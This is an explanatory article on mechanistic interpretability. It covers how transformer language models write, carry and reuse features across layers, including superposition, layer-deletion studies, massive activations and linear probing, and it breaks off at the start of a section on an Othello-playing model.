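# How language models represent and reuse features across layers

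## What a feature is and how a transformer carries it between layers

A large language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It is a neural network, so it calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Most of those numbers come from training on a huge body of text rather than from a programmer, so an engineer can print out every one and still not know what they stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean.

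A feature is a property of the text or the task that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French". Language models compute in layers, one after another, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of them. If layer 10 computes that a text is French, the result is useless unless a later layer uses it. So researchers want to know where the model stores the feature, whether it keeps the same form from layer to layer, and how later layers use it. Anyone who hopes to monitor or edit a model's internals needs to know this, because a detector that works at layer 20 may fail at layer 40 if the feature has changed form in between.

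### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a step called embedding, it then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table learned in training. Every layer adds to the vector at each token position, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers a model computes for a particular text, including the residual stream, are called activations, while the numbers that stay fixed after training are called weights.

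Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head scores the current position and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It mixes information from those positions' residual streams in these proportions and adds the result to the current position's stream. Separate sets of weights determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

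The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are the neurons. Each neuron's value passes through a simple nonlinear function, classically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix turns the neuron values back into a vector of the stream's length, and the block adds that vector to the stream.

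Put together, a layer does this to the vector at each position:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l. The MLP block receives the stream after the attention output has been added, so the two blocks start from slightly different vectors. Both blocks add to h(l) without replacing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the formula to show that the stream at layer 40 is the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks in earlier layers have added.

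After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's row, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

### Writing and reading a feature

A block writes a feature by adding a vector to the residual stream, and a later block reads it by taking a dot product with the stream.

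In a residual stream with only three numbers, a model might represent "this text is French" by the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the stream is currently (0.8, −0.6, 2), its dot product with that direction is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, so the stream does not yet indicate French. A layer then detects French and adds three times the direction, (1.8, 2.4, 0), which changes the stream to (2.6, 1.8, 2). Any later neuron whose input weights match the French direction will compute 1.56 + 1.44 + 0 = 3, the same strength that the earlier layer added.

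The first two entries of the vector together represent "French" here, and both can help represent other things as well. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual entries of the residual stream therefore have no special status. Trying to interpret a single entry, such as entry 512, is usually unproductive, so researchers have to look for directions instead.

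The same paper shows how to connect layers that are far apart. Multiplying the matrix layer 5 uses to write by the matrix layer 30 uses to read gives what the paper calls virtual weights. They describe how much layer 30 picks up of what layer 5 wrote, as if the 24 layers in between weren't there. The weights make this route available, but whether anything travels along it on a given text depends on the activations.

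### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully satisfied with any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including "cat plus car", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a model might discover that humans have no name for. They settled loosely on the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

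Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, that a feature must predict the presence of a concept and also causally affect what the model does with that concept. The causal requirement matters because a property can be readable from the stream without any later layer using it. For example, a powerful enough detector can recognize that a text is in French from almost any record of its words, whether or not the model uses that information.

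The example above also assumed that a feature is a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts and the weak version only to some.

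There is a decent argument for why the hypothesis that features are directions should often hold. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature represented in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples, including features that need several dimensions at once, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It is therefore safer to assume only the weak version of the hypothesis.

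Neurons are a special case of directions. In the MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status and makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron stands for. Often a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a much larger test, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what neurons in GPT-2 respond to. The explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

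### More features than dimensions

The most influential explanation for why single neurons often respond to unrelated features is superposition. The model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, which causes some interference between them. The residual stream creates pressure to do this because so many neurons share it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that layer 25 of a 50-layer model has about 100 times as many neurons before it as the stream has dimensions, and about as many again after it. The earlier neurons can affect the later ones only through the stream.

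A space with n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Earlier papers had speculated that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data.

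Three features, A, B and C, can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The table shows what a later layer gets when it reads all three.

| Active at full strength | Vector in the stream | Readings for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
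| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered perfectly. With two, each reads at half its true strength. A later neuron that reads only the A direction then gets the same input, 0.5, whether A and B are both at full strength or A is at half strength and B is absent. Neurons with a threshold of 0.6 would not fire for either feature. With all three active, the vectors cancel and every feature reads as zero.

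The scheme works if features are rarely active at the same time. Suppose there are three features, each active 1% of the time, independently of the others. When at least one is active, there is only about a 1% chance that two or more are. If each is active half the time, that chance rises to 57%, and the scheme no longer works. Real features seem to be much closer to the 1% case. For example, most tokens are not French, and hardly any refer to Martin Luther King.

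The experiments of Elhage and colleagues let training find the arrangement. Their network squeezes a list of features into a shorter vector with a matrix W, then tries to rebuild the list with the same matrix turned on its side, a constant for each feature (the bias) and a ReLU. For the version without the ReLU, they give the quantity that training minimises as roughly:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

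Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and Iᵢ is how important that feature is. The first sum falls as more features get a full-length direction of their own. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether positively or negatively. With these two sums alone, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. The ReLU changes this, because negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active.

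The trained networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31, and a ReLU alone can't remove this overlap. A negative bias can, but it also weakens the reading of the feature that is present.

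*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a spectrum across such toy models, in which common and important features get their own dimension or neuron and rarer ones share. These models are tiny networks with artificial data, very different from a real language model. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis for large models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own, so superposition is only one candidate explanation for polysemanticity.

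That distinction came into dispute in October 2026. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped find some of the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. One famous neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects, because it also fires for pool tables, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in Cammarata's essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, and roughly another 7% have two related jobs.

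That is very different from 1.7%, but the two numbers measure different things. For the older one, a short automated explanation had to predict how a neuron's activation varies. For the newer one, a neuron's uses only had to share a theme, and how broad that theme can be is partly up to the person judging. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

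Other recent work supports a milder version of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned dictionaries that researchers had built to replace them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

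Even if every neuron in that 50-layer model had exactly one meaning, there would still be 200 neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, all adding their outputs to the same vector. Unless most of those neurons are near-duplicates, their output directions must overlap.

### What happens to a vector after a layer writes it

Because layers only add, a written vector persists by default. In the French example, the reading stays at 3 as long as everything later layers add is perpendicular to the French direction. But several things can complicate this picture or make it wrong.

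A later layer can erase the feature by adding the same vector with a minus sign. Elhage and colleagues (2021) saw hints of this in real models. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they cancel whatever they detect. Some attention heads mostly attend to their own position and write back the negative of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues guess that erasing features frees up space in the stream, though some of these neurons and heads may do it only under certain conditions.

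A later layer can also rotate the feature by reading French along one direction, writing it along another, and erasing the original. The model still has the information, but a detector for the old direction no longer picks it up. It is not settled how common this is. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, while several earlier papers they cite found that representations change from layer to layer.

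A later layer can instead amplify the feature by adding two more units of the French direction, which raises the reading from 3 to 5. Deleting the first layer's contribution then leaves a reading of 2, which may mislead an experimenter into thinking the first layer hardly mattered.

Finally, the feature can become hard to detect as later layers add to the stream. Real transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, dividing the vector by roughly its own size, which the update formula above leaves out. Suppose the stream has length 10 just after a layer writes 3 units of French, and length 60 thirty layers later. The feature's share of the rescaled vector drops from 0.3 to 0.05, even though the 3 units are unchanged. Later additions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the French direction also add noise.

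### Three meanings of "reuse"

People who say that a model "reuses" a feature can mean quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Reuse can mean that a later layer reads a feature at the same token position where an earlier layer wrote it. For example, layer 10 writes "French" at some token, and layer 25 reads it there. *Talking Heads* (NeurIPS 2024) reports that in two language models, early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. To show this kind of reuse, the experimenter has to remove the feature from the input of a specific later component and see that component's output change, while removing an unrelated direction of similar size has no such effect. Detecting French at layer 25 isn't enough, since the vector would persist even if nothing ever read it.

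Later token positions reuse a feature through attention. For example, if the model computes a "French" feature at token 5, an attention head can copy it to token 30. A head in layer 21 reads the residual streams of earlier positions as they enter that layer, so attention can use a feature written by layer 20 only in layer 21 and above. Evidence of reuse has to rule out that the model computed the feature again from the words around token 30. If the model reused the feature, changing it at token 5 alone should change what the model computes at token 30, and blocking the heads that connect the two positions should remove that effect.

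A model can also reuse a feature across contexts, meaning that the same representation serves different texts, languages or tasks. For example, it might use one direction for "the opposite of" in both English and French prompts, or a separate one for each. Similar activations are weak evidence of reuse, because they may only reflect shared punctuation or layout. A much better test is to find the direction using only English prompts, then alter it in French prompts and check whether the output changes as expected from the English results.

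### The order of work

Consider someone who wants to establish that a real model represents "this text is French" and uses it later on. The steps build on one another:

1. Choose which layers to examine, since looking closely at every layer is expensive.
2. Read those layers, to see whether they hold the information at all.
3. Split the activations into candidate features, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.
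4. Match the candidates across layers, to tell a feature that persists from one that the model replaces or computes again.
5. Trace which later features and outputs the French feature feeds.
6. Intervene on the feature and check that those later computations change. This comes late because it needs a target: a direction to remove, a layer to remove it from, and a prediction of what should happen.
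7. Compare contexts, by repeating the intervention on other kinds of text and other tasks.

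## Choosing which layers to examine

How to interpret a failed search for the "this text is French" feature depends on the layer. At layer 2, the model may not have identified the language yet. By the last layer, it may have already used the feature and kept little besides its next-word prediction. It therefore helps to know roughly what the model computes at each layer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

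The simplest way to find out what a layer does is to delete it. The residual stream makes this easy, because the vector can skip a layer and carry on to the next one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test of this kind. Only the very first layer turned out to be crucial, and deleting any other one barely raised the model's perplexity. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 20 means it is about as unsure as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens.)

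Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They deleted each layer in turn and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models mostly kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less damage than deleting. The first layer was again the main exception, and Lad and colleagues think it works as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models.

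From these and other measurements they proposed four stages:

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features from context | Features become easier to detect, but the next-token prediction hardly improves |
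| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove bad candidates and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

On this scheme, the second stage is the natural place to look for "French". The J-lens, a readout method covered in a later section, also picks out a middle band of layers. But Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that their averages may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

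That last warning applies to deletion tests in general. If a layer does something vital on 1% of tokens, an average over a million tokens will hardly show it. The result also depends on the task. In earlier work, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test but a larger effect on maths.

The model matters even more. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed blocks of consecutive layers from several models. The table gives the perplexity of two of these models, each with 32 layers, after removing the same four layers.

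| Model | Nothing removed | Layers 3–6 removed | Layers 26–29 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 8,145.7 | 38.8 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 40.7 | 49.9 |

Removing the early block of layers destroys Pythia-6.9B's performance, but in Amber-7B it does slightly less harm than removing the late block. Testing only one of these models would therefore have been misleading about the other.

### Do later layers build new features or refine a prediction?

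Suppose layer 10 writes a "French" feature. A layer in the second half of the model could combine it with other features into something new, such as "French legal text", or could just shift the next-token probabilities towards French words. Researchers disagree about which of these the later layers mostly do.

The main evidence for refinement comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed, as a fraction of its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later outputs a lot, and much more than skipping one in the second half did.

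They then skipped a layer only up to a certain token and looked at the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. It still hurt the prediction at the current token, so the output of these layers matters there, but other layers and later positions hardly use it. This is the paper's most useful result for studying reuse, because it suggests that later tokens rarely reuse a feature that first appears in the second half.

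Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. But the point where layers switch from building to refining depends heavily on the measurement, so "the second half" is a loose description. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, on maths problems, the switch came at layer 30 when they measured where layers stop cancelling what is in the stream and start strengthening it, and at layer 40 or 45 when they compared each layer's implied prediction with the final one. In a 1.5B model, one measure gave layer 20, layer 1 or layer 24, depending on the test questions.

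Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, also favour refinement. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotate the stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotate it by small, similar amounts. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotates it less. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do similar jobs and reduce error by averaging, as averaging repeated measurements of the same thing would.

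Kim and Lim's evidence points the other way. Write g_j(h) for what layer j adds when the stream entering it is h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they calculate:

joint part = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

If this is zero, layer j adds the same vector whether or not layer i has run. For larger groups, they also subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. They then divide the joint part by the size of what the last layer in the group actually writes. Over the training of Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. (It can exceed 1 because the joint part is a difference between several vectors.)

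In all 35 combinations of model and group size, removing the joint part from the stream hurt predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size, but the gap varied widely. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. In Amber-7B, the figures were 1.8 and 1.05.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation is concentrated in a band of fairly early layers, which fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that first-half layers build on each other. Small rotations are weak evidence against such building, because a layer can add a small vector whose content depends entirely on what the previous layer wrote. Kim and Lim's measure tests for that dependence directly, so it deserves more weight here. But it counts every kind of dependence. If layer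 i only increases the norm of the residual stream, the rescaling before layer j shrinks all of j's inputs, and the joint part is nonzero even if j doesn't use the feature that i wrote.

The best guess is therefore that models do most of their building in the first half of their layers and most of their refining in the second. Qwen 3 32B is one exception. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers hardly build on one another's results from previous tokens. The model starts combining information across tokens at around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of that information.

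Researchers also disagree about whether models use more layers on harder problems. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found that they do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested five model families on a relational reasoning task and found some evidence for it. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier tasks, and models used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of reasoning got longer.

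*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) tracked the layer at which a model's final choice of token first became its top candidate. In two 32-layer models, this happened around layer 5 for words like "the" and near layer 20 for nouns and verbs. Part of that gap may be luck, since early layers often default to common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of top candidates are among the ten most common tokens, so "the" can be the top candidate early just because the default guess happened to be right. Still, failing to find a noun-related feature at layer 5 of such a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

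### How a growing stream hides a feature

The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. Each block receives a rescaled input, so at the start of training all blocks write vectors of about the same size, and the stream adds them up. Later layers could learn to write larger vectors, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training penalizes large weights, which discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers.

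Suppose layer 5 adds a "French" feature vector of length 1 to a residual stream vector of length 10. No later layer changes the feature, and by layer 60 the stream has grown to length 100.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the stream | 10 | 100 |
| Feature's share of the length | 10% | 1% |
| Feature's share of the squared length | 1% | 0.01% |
| Typical noise along the French direction | 0.16 | 1.6 |

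The last row is calculated as if the rest of the stream pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, which would put about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. The feature is much larger than this noise at layer 5 but smaller than it at layer 60. Real streams aren't random, and part of the growth may be the same for every text. Subtracting the layer's average activation removes that part and makes the feature easier to find.

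The same arithmetic applies to interventions. Deleting the "French" feature turns the vector by about 6 degrees at layer 5 and 0.6 degrees at layer 60. A weak effect at layer 60 doesn't show that the model never used the feature, since layer 20 may already have used it.

The growth of the residual stream also makes neighbouring layers look alike. If every layer adds a vector of the same size, perpendicular to all the others, the cosine similarity between the stream after layer 20 and after layer 21 is √(20/21), or about 0.98, even though layer 21 added a completely new direction.

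Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, convert the similarities between layers across a whole model into an effective number of distinct states. If the layers' updates were perpendicular and equal in size, this number would stay below 2 however many layers the model had. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored 20–44% below the value that such updates would give. They attribute most of the shortfall to correlated updates and warn against reading it as unused depth.

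Similarity can also be a bad guide in practice. In Amber-7B, Kim and Lim removed the pair of layers that was safest to remove according to a standard similarity measure, and perplexity rose from 11.0 to 55.7. Removing the pair rated riskiest raised it only to 26.9.

### Massive activations

A few very large values can distort these comparisons further. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a single entry of the stream whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

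They carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them. Setting four of them to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average score on a set of question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, while fixing them at their average values left the score unchanged. They seem to act as constants that the model stores in the stream.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations across layers. One or two early blocks write them, they persist through the middle of the model, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in layer 2 writes them and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they start at layer 7.

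If the first token's vector has an entry of 2,600 at both layer 10 and layer 20, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.9999 even when everything else in them has length 20 and is completely different. Euclidean distance instead overstates the change when the entry first appears. The vectors just before and just after that point are about 2,600 apart, almost entirely because of one number. Averaging over tokens doesn't fix this, because in a 100-token text that entry still adds 26 to the average.

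Massive activations at the first token can also make a whole layer look almost one-dimensional. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first MLP's output at the first token of LLaMA3 8B. This stopped the massive activations from forming, and most of the apparent compression in the middle layers disappeared. When Gahtan and colleagues left the first token out of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's shortfall from their benchmark grew from 24% to 41%.

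Massive activations may also make the deletion results harder to interpret. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they appear at layer 5 in Pythia-410M. Kim and Lim report that removing either of two four-layer blocks severely damaged that model, and both blocks include layer 5. Some of the damage may come from losing these constant activations rather than features of the text.

### A procedure for picking layers

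1. Sweep every layer with something cheap, such as the linear probes in the next section. If "French" is detectable from layer 12 to layer 40, run the expensive methods near the start, middle and end of that range.
2. Plot the length of the stream at every layer and token position. Leave the first token, and any other token with massive activations, out of averages and similarity scores. Don't zero those entries in the running model, because that can break it.
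3. Normalise before comparing layers, by subtracting each layer's average activation and dividing by the typical length of what remains. Scale interventions to the length of the stream, and compare each one with a random direction of the same size. To find out what a single layer did, look at what it added and not at the whole stream.
4. Report relative depth alongside the layer number. Layer 20 is 83% of the way through a 24-layer model but only 31% of the way through a 64-layer one. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Qwen2.5 14B and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, though they tested only that one pair.
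5. Repeat the sweep on a second model size, and preferably a second family, before claiming anything about language models in general. If the feature is missing from one layer, report that it is missing from that layer.

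## Testing with probes whether a layer holds the information

A linear probe is the easiest way to test whether a layer holds a feature such as "this text is French". It is a small classifier that takes one activation vector and predicts a label. The language model stays frozen, so the probe can use only what is already in the vector.

### Training a probe at every layer

1. Collect labelled texts. For French, that could be a few thousand passages, half of them in other languages, matched for topic and length.
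2. Pick a token position and save the residual stream there after every layer. At the word "maison", the embedding already gives the language away. At a comma it doesn't, so a probe that works there must rely on information that attention brought over from earlier words.
3. Split the texts into training, tuning and test sets, keeping related texts together. If "Je m'appelle Marie" is in the training set and "Je m'appelle Paul" is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the template.
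4. Fit a separate probe at each layer and plot its test score against depth.

The third step can noticeably change the result. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers one task over another. When they held out whole topics, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma-3-27B and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a similar test that holds out each of 29 datasets in turn.

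The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

P(French | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is the probe's direction, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into a probability. Training chooses w and b to maximise the following quantity, as given in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026):

Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] − |w|²/(2γ)

The label yᵢ is 1 for French and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to French. The last term penalises long w, more heavily when γ is small. Probes need a constraint like this because, with 4,096 entries per vector and only 1,000 training texts, some w will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the layer holds the information, so the probe is judged by its test score.

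### Logistic regression or difference of means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the French activations, average the others, and subtract:

w = mean(French) − mean(not French)

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose French lies along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8), and the texts vary in both independently. An activation is t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8), with t = 1 for French and −1 otherwise, and f = 2 for formal texts and −2 for informal ones. Formality averages out, so the difference of means points along (1, 0), the French direction. But this direction classifies poorly. An informal French text projects onto it at 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, on the wrong side of zero.

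Logistic regression finds a direction near (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to formality. Every French text scores 0.8 and every other text scores −0.8, so the classifier makes no errors. But the direction is 37 degrees away from French. Adding it to the stream would also make the text less formal, because it equals 1.25 units of French minus 0.75 units of formality.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on true and false statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, even though the two probes classified those statements about equally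 well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

Logistic regression is therefore better for a detector that will run on texts like its training data, while difference of means is better for finding a direction to edit or compare between layers. The main weakness of difference of means is that the direction includes anything that differs on average between the two groups. If the French texts in the dataset are more formal, formality ends up in the "French" direction, so the matching in step 1 is essential.

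### What a high score shows

A high score shows only that a probe can extract the information. No layer can hold more information about the text than the text itself does, so depth changes how easily a probe can extract the information.

The model may also not use the information a probe finds. Gilg and colleagues tried to change which of two tasks a model chose by adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. This moved the probability of choosing the boosted task by 0.94 in Gemma but only 0.06 in Qwen, although the Qwen probe was slightly more accurate. The Qwen test used just ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen routes each token through different sub-networks, which may weaken this kind of edit. Still, the result is a reason not to infer use from accuracy. Even in Gemma, the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, while edits worked best at layer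 23 and stopped working above layer 35. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses a feature. A stronger test, described in a later section, is to erase the property and check what the model can no longer do.

### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A powerful probe can also learn the task itself, using raw material in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard check for this. They probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated:

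selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task but can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

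Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the raw words, so its small lead in accuracy may come from word identity. An accuracy gap of half a point is weak evidence that one layer holds more of the information than another.

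*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations encode which word they came from, so a high control score partly reflects how easily the word's identity can be read from them.

Researchers now often shuffle the labels between examples instead. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50% on a two-way task, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This test catches overfitting but not a probe's reliance on surface cues in the text, because shuffling also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

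Catching that requires a text-only baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains a classifier on surface features of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences, and treats its score as a floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known probes are about as accurate as a classifier that sees only the text. Published probes identified users' age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy, and Garg's text-only classifier scored 92–98% on the same conversations. Other probes are much more accurate than the text-only classifier. When Garg trained that classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, it identified true statements 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while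 the published probes reached 97%.

By this standard, "this text is French" is an awkward feature to probe for, because letter sequences identify French almost perfectly and a probe can hardly do better than a classifier that sees only the text. Probing the residual stream at commas helps, because a comma itself doesn't indicate the language. But even a network with random weights mixes some information about earlier words into the comma's vector, so an untrained copy of the model is a useful second baseline.

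### The Othello board

A well-known example of a misleading probe result comes from a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received lists of moves but never a board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

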